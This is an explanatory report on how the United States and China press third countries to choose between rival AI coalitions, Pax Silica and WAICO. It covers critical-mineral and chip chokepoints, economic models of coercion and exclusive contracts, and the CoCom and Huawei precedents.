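# Bloc formation in US-China AI competition: how third countries are pressed to choose between rival AI partnerships

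## The AI supply chain and the rival coalitions being built around it

In August 2026 Reuters reviewed a leaked draft letter in which the US State Department warned 35 governments that they could not belong to both Washington's AI coalition and a competing one. The draft did not name China, but a US official explained its purpose by telling Reuters "you can't have it both ways", according to the Reuters report carried by TechCentral.

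The letter is part of a wider contest between the United States and China over whose AI the rest of the world will use. Each wants other states to buy its chips, run its models and adopt its rules, and each has founded a coalition to achieve this. A *third country* is any other state that both want as an AI partner. Kazakhstan has minerals, the United Arab Emirates has energy and money, and Malaysia has plants that package and test chips. Many such countries would rather deal with both powers than pick one. If enough of them picked one, the result would be *AI blocs*, groups of states that share one great power's AI supply chain and rules and limit their use of the rival's. How hard either power can press third countries depends largely on what it can withhold, so this section starts with the supply chain.

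### From ore to model

The *AI stack* is the set of layers a country needs to build and run AI: minerals, energy, chips, data centres, models and applications. No country leads in all of them.

The AI supply chain starts with minerals. Chips, and the magnets and batteries in the equipment around them, need modest amounts of materials that occur in many countries but are refined in few. *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), a summary of new International Energy Agency (IEA) data by the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), gives China's share of world refining as 94 percent for battery-grade graphite, 84 percent for the rare earths used in magnets, 76 percent for cobalt and 74 percent for lithium. China mines 59 percent of the world's rare earths but only 2 to 8 percent of its copper, cobalt and nickel ore, though Chinese companies own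 many mines abroad.

The top refining country's share of magnet rare earths was above 90 percent until 2025, and the IEA attributes the drop to new projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia. Refining of most other minerals has become more concentrated. Excluding rare earths, the top refining country's average share rose from 70 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025.

Gallium, a metal used in lasers, telecommunications equipment and some specialised chips, is the extreme case. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, a short survey for the US Geological Survey, attributes 99 percent of the world's primary production to China. Economists and officials call a stage of the supply chain a *chokepoint* when so few suppliers control it that they can cut others off. Trade statistics can hide a chokepoint. American buyers got only 18 percent of their gallium metal directly from China between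 2021 and 2024, and 44 percent from Canada and Germany. But neither Canada nor Germany produces primary gallium, so the metal they sell must come from scrap or from imported raw metal, almost all of which is produced in China.

China has used this position. In August 2023 it placed gallium under *export control*, which requires government permission to send a product or technology to a foreign country or person, and in December 2024 it banned gallium sales to the United States. It suspended the ban in November 2025. The suspension now runs until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Since October 2022, American export controls have covered a different layer of the supply chain, advanced chips and the machines that make them.

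Both governments also write *extraterritorial rules*, which apply to goods or transactions outside their own territory. In October 2025, China announced one for products that foreign factories make with Chinese rare earths or processing technology. Beijing paused it for a year the following month, after a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, and has since extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The IEA estimates that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That figure is the value of the goods that depend on the materials, so it is more an upper limit on the damage than a forecast. Under the US equivalent, the Foreign Direct Product Rule, a South Korean company, for example, may need Washington's permission to sell China something it made in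 South Korea with US technology.

The markets for these minerals are small, but a shortage can stop production in much larger industries. US imports of gallium metal cost about $15 million in 2025, and the IEA calculates that a tripling of rare-earth prices would add 0.1 percent to the cost of a car. Yet when China restricted exports of seven rare earths in April 2025, some carmakers had to halt production for a time because they could not get the magnets their cars need.

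Further up the stack, the United States and its allies have the advantage, although the United States makes few of the most advanced chips itself. The American companies Nvidia and AMD dominate AI chip design. *Pax Silica*, an analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Madrid think tank, puts the lead over China at the chip frontier at six to 18 months. At the start of the Biden administration, Washington had aimed for four to five years.

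Companies that design chips mostly pay other companies, called foundries, to make them. The largest foundry by far is TSMC of Taiwan. The market-research firm Counterpoint Research put its share of the foundry market at 75 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 73 percent in the previous quarter. Samsung of South Korea had 6.4 percent, and SMIC, a Chinese company, came third. SMIC is gaining on Samsung, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). But these rankings include sales of older chips, so they are weak evidence about who can make the best AI processors. South Korea matters more for memory chips, which hold a model's parameters close to the processor while it computes. Samsung and SK Hynix, another South Korean company, are the main producers.

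Foundries need lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on these machines, while Japan leads in ultra-pure materials and other critical machinery. Across the chip supply chain, the Elcano Royal Institute counts more than 50 points at which a single region holds over 65 percent of the world market. Several of the most important are controlled by neither the United States nor China. Washington needs a coalition largely because it cannot keep advanced chips from China without the cooperation of Dutch, Japanese, Taiwanese and South Korean firms.

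Data centres are harder to assign to a country. Besides chips, they need land, cooling, capital and a lot of electricity, all of which many third countries can offer. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the United Arab Emirates and Qatar bring energy and state investment funds to the US-led coalition. Chinese investors have meanwhile put data centres in Malaysia and Singapore, where they could use advanced chips that they could not legally import into China. These centres were unsuitable for sensitive data or military work because they were under foreign jurisdiction. A Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia full of American chips could be counted as Chinese, Malaysian or American, and a table of national shares would not resolve this.

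The United States and China lead in different kinds of AI models. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic make the strongest *frontier models*, the most capable available at a given time. They keep these models proprietary, so customers reach them over the internet and the company can refuse service. Chinese companies lead in *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Alibaba's are the best known. The Fortune newsletter that carried Lazarus's *Washington tells allies to pick a side in the AI race* (2026) also reported that Alibaba's AI had become the most downloaded in the world. Downloads don't measure regular use, but nobody can take back a downloaded model the way a company can cancel a subscription. China could still withhold future models, and TechCentral's report mentions that Beijing is weighing limits on foreign access to some of its best ones.

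### The two coalitions

The American coalition, Pax Silica, is based on a non-binding declaration about AI supply chains. It began with seven signatories in December 2025 and had 25 by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. A separate AI Opportunity Statement sets out shared aims on AI and was signed by the same 35 governments to which the State Department addressed its draft.

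China's answer is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a treaty body that Beijing presents as a way to build AI capacity in poorer countries. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, according to a state news agency report on People's Daily Online, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). By November it had 38 founding members, and China was the first of them to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). China's embassy in Washington responded to the leaked letter by objecting to the politicisation of trade and technology.

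In August 2026 Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both coalitions. This is a clear case of *hedging*, which means keeping useful ties with both great powers so as not to depend on either. In its draft letter, the State Department made an *exclusivity demand*, a condition that a partner must give up cooperation with the rival power. It wrote that a signature on the Pax Silica Declaration "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones.

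### Three degrees of alignment

A government might take at least three different steps, some of which require it to give up far more than others. News reports tend to overlook these differences and treat any country that has signed an agreement as having chosen a side.

A third country can sign a declaration, which commits it to little. In the text of the Pax Silica Declaration published by the Lithuanian government, signatories "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" and "understand the importance" of cooperating on enforcement, wording that keeps their options open. The AI Opportunity Statement sounds firmer. PYMNTS's *US Weighs Banning Nations From Pax Silica* quotes a State Department page saying that partners must commit to "aligning its AI supply chains with those of the United States". Even so, Reuters describes the agreement as symbolic. Joining WAICO is a larger formal commitment,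 because a treaty normally needs domestic approval after it is signed, but membership still does not oblige a country to buy Chinese chips.

A government, or the companies under it, can also buy one power's technology. Purchases cost money and create dependence, as engineers learn one system and contracts run for years, but customers can still buy from the other side. A company could technically run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips in a data centre paid for by a Gulf investment fund. Buying does not show political sympathy either. In December 2025 Washington authorised sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip though no longer the newest, to approved customers in China, which is not a US partner. The Elcano Royal Institute distinguishes allies, who help make the technology, from clients, who only buy it on terms Washington sets. It expects allies to get chips first in a shortage.

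Finally, a country can give up the rival's technology by stripping out equipment, barring a supplier from tenders, or telling its firms to stop using certain models. The government then has to pay for replacements, forgo whatever the rival sold more cheaply, and risk retaliation. The Elcano Royal Institute judges that Israel and the United Arab Emirates have taken clear steps towards decoupling from China and received a place in the American coalition in return. Such steps may still leave a good deal of Chinese technology in use. Only this last kind of alignment produces an AI bloc in the sense defined above, because countries can sign on to a coalition and still buy from everyone.

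Countries can take these steps in any order. ASML stopped selling its advanced lithography machines to China under American pressure, and the Dutch government accepted controls under which ASML, the country's most valuable technology company, lost part of a huge market. Yet the Atlantic Council reported that in the months after Pax Silica's launch, the Netherlands chose to remain a non-signatory partner despite repeated American invitations. Kazakhstan signed with both sides, and its signatures alone do not show whose chips its ministries use.

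The passages Reuters quoted from the State Department's draft concern membership. A government could comply by staying out of WAICO and still run Alibaba's models on Chinese servers. Reuters describes the larger American aim as starving China of the resources it needs for the most advanced AI, which would take much more than keeping countries out of WAICO.

### Timeline

- January 2025: The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Framework, a three-tier licensing system for AI computing power, from which, as the Atlantic Council notes, the Trump administration later withdraws.
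- October 2025: China extends its rare-earth controls to some foreign-made products, then pauses the new measures in November, as AsiaOne reported.
- December 2025: Seven countries sign the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington, by ITIF's count.
- June 2026: The EU joins Pax Silica, as announced in the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), and Washington names ten new signatory countries, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).
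- 16 July 2026: Twenty-nine countries sign the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, according to People's Daily Online.
- Mid-August 2026: The State Department's draft letter becomes public, as Stanciuc recounted in *Pax Silica* (2026).
- 6 November 2026: China's legislature ratifies the WAICO agreement, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).
- Mid-November 2026: The United States and nine partners sign the San Francisco Declaration on safeguarding sensitive AI technology, as Combs reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026).

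## Why a great power would make partners choose, and when it works

If the United States makes a country that buys AI from both powers choose between them, the country may choose China, and the United States would then lose the sales and whatever influence came with them. A great power might take that risk to deny its rival inputs and markets, to stop controlled technology from leaking through shared partners, to win enough customers to set technical standards, or to show resolve. A demand that serves one of these aims may undermine another.

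### Four motives

A great power can hold back its rival by denying it supplies or foreign customers. Without certain chips or machines, the rival cannot build the best AI, and with fewer foreign sales it has less money to develop the next generation. The usual objection is that cutting China off only makes it build its own chips sooner. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Beijing already expects Washington to cut it off at any time and subsidises its chip industry regardless. Strict controls would therefore add little to that effort, while slowing Chinese AI in the meantime.

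In the Elcano Royal Institute's analysis of Pax Silica, Stanciuc doubts that denial is still the main American aim. On this reading, Washington sells China chips that a newer generation has already surpassed, and the revenue helps pay for the generation after that. The H200 sales fit this account better than they fit a policy of pure denial. But Washington has not given up on denial. After direct American pressure, South Korean firms restricted memory chip sales to China and upgrades to their Chinese plants. China's paused rule on foreign products containing its rare earths could similarly be used for denial against the United States.

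A separate worry is that advanced chips can leak to a rival even through a friendly country. Stanciuc describes smugglers moving them to China through the United Arab Emirates, Taiwan and other places. The risk depends on whether a partner checks its customs warehouses and data centres, whatever its foreign policy. American officials talk about this in terms of trust. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, hosted Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg to discuss Pax Silica. It described the premise of Pax Silica as being that the most prosperous and secure countries will be those that put resilient supply chains and "trusted technologies" first.

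A great power may make partners choose because it wants more customers for its AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that Trump's advisers reasoned that countries need AI and must get it from either the United States or China, and that the president could assemble a coalition of willing trading partners to rival China. A larger market spreads the enormous cost of developing chips and models. It also attracts programmers, who prefer to write for widely used systems, and their software gives other customers a reason to buy those systems. Stanciuc doubts that this locks customers in firmly. Chinese engineers design their systems to run on several kinds of chips and can move between them within months. A small country's health ministry would probably find switching much harder.

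Lastly, a government may want to show resolve. Stanciuc reads the Pax Silica Declaration mainly as a signal, since it introduced no new chip policy. Signals are more convincing when the sender gives something up, as a government does when it turns away a paying customer. A draft letter is a weak signal by that standard. When the draft leaked, Reuters could not establish when Washington meant to send it, according to The Jerusalem Post.

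### Where the leverage comes from

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of how trade gives one country power over another in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), with Nazi Germany's trade in south-eastern Europe in mind. Trade benefits both sides, so either can hurt the other by stopping it. The side that would find it harder to replace the other is the dependent one. A large country can therefore gain power over a small one just by buying a lot from it. By the late 1930s Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, but these made up a very small part of Germany's own trade, so Bulgaria was by far the more dependent of the two.

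Hirschman called this the influence effect. His other mechanism, the supply effect, is the strength a country gains by stockpiling resources and trading with reliable partners. The economic historian Barry Eichengreen, writing on interest.co.nz, sees the supply effect today in rare-earth stockpiles and the push for self-sufficiency in chips. Pax Silica combines the two effects, since it promises its members safer supplies and gives Washington more influence over them.

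Trade flows can be a very misleading measure of this kind of dependence. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) points out that Hirschman defined dependence by how easily a country could find other buyers and sellers, but that he and nearly everyone after him measured it by existing trade flows. A company might spend most of its AI budget on an American model and be able to switch in a week, while a chip plant that spends almost nothing on gallium might have no other supplier.

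Hirschman mostly studied pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, studied networks and argued that they concentrate power even when nobody plans it. New users join the services that already have the most users because they can reach more people there. Central firms also learn more than the rest, which attracts still more partners. After a while most of the traffic runs through a few hubs, and leaving them is hard unless everyone else leaves too. SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

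A state with jurisdiction over a hub can read the information passing through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies concerned. The United States, with European help, could do both to users of SWIFT. It could also collect vast amounts of internet data from American companies, but it had no legal means of making those companies cut other countries off.

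Advanced chips fit this theory well because a few firms supply the world, and Washington has spent years building the export-control rules to direct them. But some of those firms are Dutch, Taiwanese or South Korean, and Farrell and Newman expect states to need each other's cooperation when the hubs lie in several jurisdictions. Open-weight models fit the theory badly because once a user has downloaded one, there is no traffic to watch or block. In this respect they resemble oil, Farrell and Newman's example of a market with too many suppliers for any one state to control.

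### Why buyers sign exclusive contracts

A power with leverage can hurt a partner that refuses an exclusivity demand, but the demand might also succeed because each partner expects the others to give in. The best-known model of this comes from antitrust law. Aaron Director and Edward Levi argued in 1956 that no monopolist could profit by paying customers to boycott a competitor. Monopoly prices cost buyers more than they earn the monopolist, because they also prevent sales that would have benefited both. Buyers would therefore ask for more than exclusivity was worth to the monopolist.

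*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) showed how a seller could get buyers to sign exclusive contracts while paying them almost nothing. In a market of 100 identical buyers where a newcomer needs 15 to cover its costs, the incumbent only has to sign up 86 to keep it out. If a buyer expects the others to refuse, she should refuse too, because the newcomer will enter and offer a lower price. If she expects them to sign, the newcomer will stay out whatever she does, so she loses nothing by signing. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that no buyer can do better by changing her decision alone. All the buyers would prefer that everyone refuse, but they can easily end up signing.

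An incumbent seller that approaches buyers one at a time can end up paying nothing for their signatures. Suppose it needs 90 signatures out of 100 to keep a newcomer out, and earns 10 from each buyer if it succeeds. A buyer whose signature mattered would want 14. At that price, 90 signatures would cost 1,260 and bring in only 1,000. But if the incumbent has already spent 980 on the first 70, it will certainly go on, because 20 more signatures would cost 280 and secure 300 from the remaining 30 buyers. The next ten buyers can see that refusing would not save the newcomer, since the incumbent would buy the 20 signatures from the others. They therefore sign for nothing, and so do the rest. Once the first 70 buyers foresee this, they have no reason to hold out for money either.

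This argument applies only partly to AI, because the newcomer in it lacked customers, while China has a home market of 1.4 billion people. However many countries agree to exclude them, Chinese firms will still make chips and train models. But a demand for exclusivity could keep them out of a particular region, where they need enough local business to pay for engineers and data centres. Replying to critics in *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) agreed that exclusion is normally unprofitable and works only under limited conditions.

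The part about expectations applies better to governments. A government that expects its neighbours to join an American bloc has less reason to hold out alone. Rasmusen and colleagues thought exclusion unlikely when buyers can easily talk to one another, which governments do all the time. But Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, an experiment based on the same model, found that it also matters whether the seller can vary its offers. When the seller had to offer everyone the same terms, communication among buyers made exclusion less likely and the offers more generous. When buyers could communicate, exclusion was more likely if the seller could offer them different terms, and sellers then used divide-and-conquer offers. If governments behave at all like the subjects, sending one letter to 35 countries is less effective than bargaining with each separately. Stanciuc notes that Washington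 already prefers to deal with European capitals one by one, and that its National Security Strategy describes a fragmented Europe as an advantage.

### How coercion drives partners away

The buyers in these models can only sign or refuse. Governments can also prepare years ahead. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, built a model around this in three stages:

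1. Every government sets taxes, subsidies and restrictions that steer its own firms towards domestic or foreign suppliers.
2. One country, the hegemon, tells foreign firms to accept its terms or lose its inputs.
3. Everyone produces and trades.

Suppose a firm earns V with the hegemon's inputs and V₀ without them, and meeting the hegemon's demands costs it T. The firm accepts as long as V − T is at least V₀. The hegemon therefore raises its demands until T = V − V₀, which leaves the firm no better off than it would have been without the hegemon.

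The hegemon's power therefore depends on V₀. The hegemon wants V₀ low, so it discourages foreign firms from using alternatives. For a third country, Chinese technology is one of the alternatives to American technology, and an exclusivity demand removes it. The target's government wants V₀ high and has to act in the first stage, because nobody can build a payment system in the week after losing one. In the simplest version of the model, every government subsidises its home alternative and bars its firms from using the hegemon's service at all. This leaves the hegemon with no power and all the countries worse off than if coercion had been impossible.

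Clayton and colleagues say that complete separation is an extreme result, and their fuller model produces only a tendency in that direction. Their remedy is for the hegemon to limit its own power over partners. If it can credibly promise to take only a small share of what partners earn, they return to its network, and both sides do better. This gives Washington a selfish reason to accept rules about when it may cut a partner off.

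The model also implies that a hegemon loses power quickly as alternatives appear. A hegemon with 95 percent of the supply of some input is much stronger than one with 85 percent, because the extra 10 percent available elsewhere gives a medium-sized country another source. By this logic, Chinese AI chips could weaken Washington's position even if their sales remain far below Nvidia's. Similarly, the recent fall in China's share of magnet rare-earth refining may have reduced its power more than the size of the drop suggests.

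Washington can put pressure on companies, as the Foreign Direct Product Rule does, or on governments, as demands about membership do. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) compares the two. Companies are often easier to pressure, because a company weighs only its own cost of complying, which may be small next to what the great power gains. But a government can make domestic companies comply even when the great power has no direct leverage over them.

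The argument so far assumes a single hegemon. *Pecuniary Externality, Ideology and Sphere of Influence* (2022) models two superpowers, an established one that moves first and an emerging one that follows. When small countries depend little on either, neither forms a club. At middling levels of dependence, the established power forms a club and deters its rival from forming one. At high levels, each power leads a club, and the two clubs are equal in size. If the model applies to AI, growing dependence might favour the United States for a while and then split the world in two. However, the model assumes that small countries are all alike, while real ones such as Kazakhstan and the Netherlands differ.

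### A worked example

Suppose a third country values its American AI partnership at 10 and its Chinese one at 6. The two overlap slightly, so together they are worth 15 rather than 16. If Washington then demands exclusivity, the country keeps the American partnership and loses 5 without receiving anything in return.

Suppose Washington may cut off access, with probability r, and a country that has given up China cannot quickly go back. The American partnership alone is then worth 10(1 − r). Once r exceeds 0.4, this is less than the 6 that China's partnership is worth, and the country leaves for China. But China cuts countries off too. If it does so with probability s, its partnership is worth 6(1 − s), and the country stays with Washington only while 10(1 − r) exceeds 6(1 − s).

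| US cut-off risk (r) | Chinese cut-off risk (s) | US only | China only | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 | United States |
| 0.3 | 0 | 7 | 6 | United States |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 6 | China |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 5 | 4.8 | United States |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 4 | 4.8 | China |

With a Chinese cut-off risk of 0.2, the country tolerates an American risk of up to 0.52 instead of 0.4. Each power's threats therefore help the other recruit partners. Events such as the June 2026 cut-off of foreign access to frontier models raise the American risk (r), and Chinese mineral bans raise the Chinese risk (s).

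Whether Washington gains from the demand is a separate calculation. Suppose there are ten such countries, each worth 8 to Washington as a partner that also deals with China, and an additional d if it gives China up. Without a demand, Washington gets 80. If it makes the demand and three countries leave, it gets 7 × (8 + d), which is more than 80 only when d is more than about 3.4. If five leave, d has to be more than 8. These figures ignore any harm from giving China an exclusive partner. If that were included, d would have to be even larger.

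The answer depends on the motive. A country that makes lithography machines or hosts huge numbers of advanced chips has a large d, because its dealings with China could do real damage. For a country that only buys chatbots, d is close to zero, which leaves little besides the 8. Demanding exclusivity therefore makes most sense for denial and for stopping leaks. It can easily backfire as a way to win scale, because it turns customers away.

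The country may also doubt the threat, because it knows that if it refuses, Washington would still rather have its 8 than nothing. If it refuses anyway, Washington must either carry out the threat at a loss or pay at least 5 for exclusivity. Punishing one country at a loss might persuade the other nine by showing resolve.

### Cold War export controls

The United States has tried to organise its partners' technology trade before. From 1950 to 1994, it and its allies ran CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. CoCom kept lists of weapons and civilian technology that members agreed not to sell to the Soviet bloc or China without permission. It had no treaty. Members made decisions unanimously, and each enforced the lists through its own export licences. By the end, it had 17 members, which were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland.

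Washington gave Western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan and defended it against the Soviet Union, the target of the Western export-control lists. It also threatened, in the Battle Act of 1951, to end aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, though presidents made exceptions for allies. Switzerland was neutral and never joined CoCom, the group that kept the lists, but even it informally agreed that year to limit such exports.

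The allies complied up to a point. They got the lists shortened in 1954. In 1957 Britain dropped the stricter rules for China, and most members followed. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to deliver anyway, and Washington backed down after five months. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian firm also broke the rules by selling the Soviet Union about $17 million of machine tools and controllers that could make submarine propellers quieter. Congress later banned imports from the firms for three years.

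In 1987 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that national-security export controls had cost the American economy about $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985 alone. It is hard to say how far CoCom held back Soviet technology, because Soviet planning also did much to hold it back. CoCom did succeed in coordinating its members over a long period, but it never asked them to choose a trading partner. West Germany could buy Soviet gas and sell Moscow steel pipe while refusing to sell it advanced computers. In the terms of the worked example, CoCom asked members to give up only the small part of the relationship with the highest d.

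### The campaign against Huawei

From 2019 American officials urged other countries to keep Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, out of their 5G mobile networks, but offered most of them little in return. They warned allies, including Germany, that the United States might share less intelligence with those that refused. In 2020 the State Department brought the effort together as the Clean Network, a list of countries and phone companies that it judged free of untrusted suppliers. Ecuador was an exception in getting money. In January 2021 a US development bank agreed to provide it with up to $2.8 billion, partly to repay Chinese loans, in a deal tied to the Clean Network. No American company sold a comparable alternative to Huawei's equipment, and the main alternatives came from Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland.

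The State Department eventually counted about 60 countries in the Clean Network, including almost all EU members. But in June 2023, by the European Commission's count, only ten of the 27 members had restricted or excluded Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier.

American pressure on Britain to exclude Huawei worked only after Washington made Huawei's equipment a worse option. In January 2020, after more than a year of American lobbying, Britain decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 percent of the less sensitive parts of its networks. In May, Washington cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. British security officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for equipment built with replacement chips, and in July the government banned new purchases of Huawei 5G equipment and ordered phone companies to remove existing equipment by the end of 2027. It estimated that this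 would cost up to £2 billion and delay the 5G rollout by two to three years.

Others also bore financial costs. After Sweden banned Huawei in October 2020, Ericsson's share of a large China Mobile 5G contract fell from 11 percent the year before to about 2 percent. The United States set aside about $5 billion to help its smaller carriers replace Chinese equipment. Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021, largely because of the chip controls, but it remained the world's biggest supplier of telecoms equipment.

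Some hedgers refused. Washington wanted the United Arab Emirates to drop Huawei as part of a $23 billion arms package that included F-35s, and in December 2021 the Emiratis suspended the talks. A few years later the same government took the steps away from China that Stanciuc describes, in return for a place at the AI frontier. Hirschman's theory offers a plausible reason for the change. The Emirates could do without another fighter jet, but nobody else could sell them chips as good as Nvidia's.

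### The case for and against letting partners hedge

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who heads the consultancy Eurasia Group, objected to the American demand within days of the leak. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026), he called Pax Silica "good" and "overdue", but thought tying it to a choice between the United States and China was a mistake. Many governments already worry about depending too much on Washington, and he doubted that they would bet on Trump policies that "might not have staying power". In terms of the worked example, he is claiming that r is high and that exclusivity makes countries notice it. He also questioned whether AI is a zero-sum contest and wanted more global coordination to manage its risks.

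Farrell and Newman made the related point in 2019 that an adversary such as Russia can complain about American control of a network but has few means of replacing it. European allies own or could build important hubs, so the greater danger to American power is that they decide Washington has abused its position and start to leave. Farrell and Newman also note that China reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips when Washington cut ZTE off from its suppliers. Stanciuc adds that a coalition built around the frontier leaves room for China elsewhere, as countries outside the coalition may end up buying Chinese hardware and adapting their systems to it.

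Washington replies in its draft letter that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The serious argument behind this slogan is that a trusted supply chain is only as secure as its least careful member, so a country that hedges puts the others at risk as well as itself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of 25 members has a 2 percent chance per year of letting a critical technology through to China. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 40 percent. Each member gets the full benefit of its own business with China but bears only a small part of the damage from a leak. Members left to themselves will therefore hedge more than the group would want, and the most careful may stop sharing anything valuable.

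This is a good argument for conditions on partners, but a weaker one for exclusive membership. A country could stay out of every Chinese-led organisation and still have incompetent customs inspectors. CoCom dealt with the same danger by listing the goods that mattered, and its members put up with that for more than four decades. A partner that distrusts Washington is also much more likely to accept a narrow demand. If the country in the worked example had to give up only the most sensitive part of its Chinese partnership, worth 1, it would keep 14 instead of the 10 it would have under full exclusivity, and would still have 5 if Washington cut it off. It would then leave for China only if it put the risk of an American cut-off above 89 percent, compared with 40 percent under full exclusivity.

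## Pax Silica and the demand that members stay out of China's organisation

The State Department's draft letter would add a strict condition to a very loose agreement. The Pax Silica Declaration is about 500 words long and never uses "shall" or "must". Its signatories affirm, recognise, encourage and intend. This makes the coalition easy to join, and it more than tripled in size within eight months. But signing the declaration did not commit members to staying out of other organisations.

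### What signatories agree to

The full text appears in the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Most of it concerns supply chains. Signatories say they want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and find reliable suppliers that follow fair market practices. They encourage partnerships in transport and at every layer of the AI stack, from refining minerals to building frontier models. They expect private companies to do much of the work, and they set no targets for how much a country should buy, build or stop importing.

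Signatories also announce shared efforts on "investment security practices". Governments usually do this through investment screening, which lets them review and block foreign purchases of sensitive companies. The text does not list sectors to screen or investors to turn away. The signatories do not name China either, but they complain of overcapacity, dumping and "non-market practices", accusations that Western governments regularly make against Chinese industry.

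On sensitive technology, the signatories speak of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies", wording that leaves each government with its own export controls. Unlike CoCom's members, they have no common list of controlled goods and need nobody's consent to make exceptions.

The signatories also want to build "trusted information networks", including fibre-optic cables and data centres, but they do not define "trusted". Judging by the Clean Network, a new signatory can guess that Washington means networks without Chinese suppliers, but the signatory has not promised to remove any equipment.

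The Declaration is non-binding and provides for no secretariat, budget or voting rule. It has no admission tests or expulsion procedure, and the word "member" does not appear in it.

Firmer commitments tend to be in separate bilateral agreements with Washington. The day before the launch, Japan and the United States signed a joint statement in which they welcomed Pax Silica and recalled the memorandums their leaders and ministers had recently signed on critical minerals, shipbuilding, and science and technology. Japan would still have those memorandums if Pax Silica ended.

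### How the coalition grew

| Period | New signatory states | Total |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| January–February 2026 | India, Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 10 |
| March–May 2026 | Finland, Norway, Philippines, Sweden | 14 |
| June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Panama, Paraguay, Portugal | 24 |
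| July 2026 | Italy | 25 |

These totals match ITIF's count and MLex's report on the June newcomers. They leave out the EU, for which the European Commission signed in June, and the Netherlands, which was at first a non-signing partner. By June, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed the Netherlands as a member. Counting both gives 27.

Accounts of the launch differ even more. The Atlantic Council counted eleven signatories instead of seven. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among those who signed in December. Membership has probably had few practical consequences so far, since careful observers disagree about who the members are.

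Taiwan is only an observer, along with Canada and Estonia, according to *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026), an article by Azattyq Asia, the Russian-language Central Asian service of the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. Instead of signing the Declaration, Taiwan issued a joint statement about it with the United States in January 2026. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* noted that American officials have hinted Taiwan may sign later.

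The coalition's character changed as it grew. At CSIS, a Washington think tank, Under Secretary Helberg described Pax Silica as an economic security coalition between "the world's most technologically advanced economies". That description fits the founders well but not Paraguay or El Salvador, and Chile, Argentina and Kazakhstan more obviously offer minerals than advanced technology. To secure minerals, the coalition has to recruit beyond close American allies, and many of the other countries available sell to China, borrow from it or share a border with it. Washington was therefore likely to end up with members that hedge between the US and China.

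### The AI Opportunity Statement

At the Washington summit on 25 June 2026, 35 countries signed a second text, the AI Opportunity Statement. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives its official title as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. It deals more with how countries should develop, finance and regulate AI than the Declaration does, which is mainly about supply chains and their security.

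The Statement's signatories support policies that "advance technological innovation and promote investment". They aim for a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies and citizens can test, deploy and scale up AI. They want this AI to be "secure and trusted", but the text does not discuss safety or AI's risks. MLex summarised the Statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Washington probably intended that, but the signatories name no law they would repeal or avoid. A government with a strict AI law could sign the Statement, keep the law and argue that clear rules attract investors.

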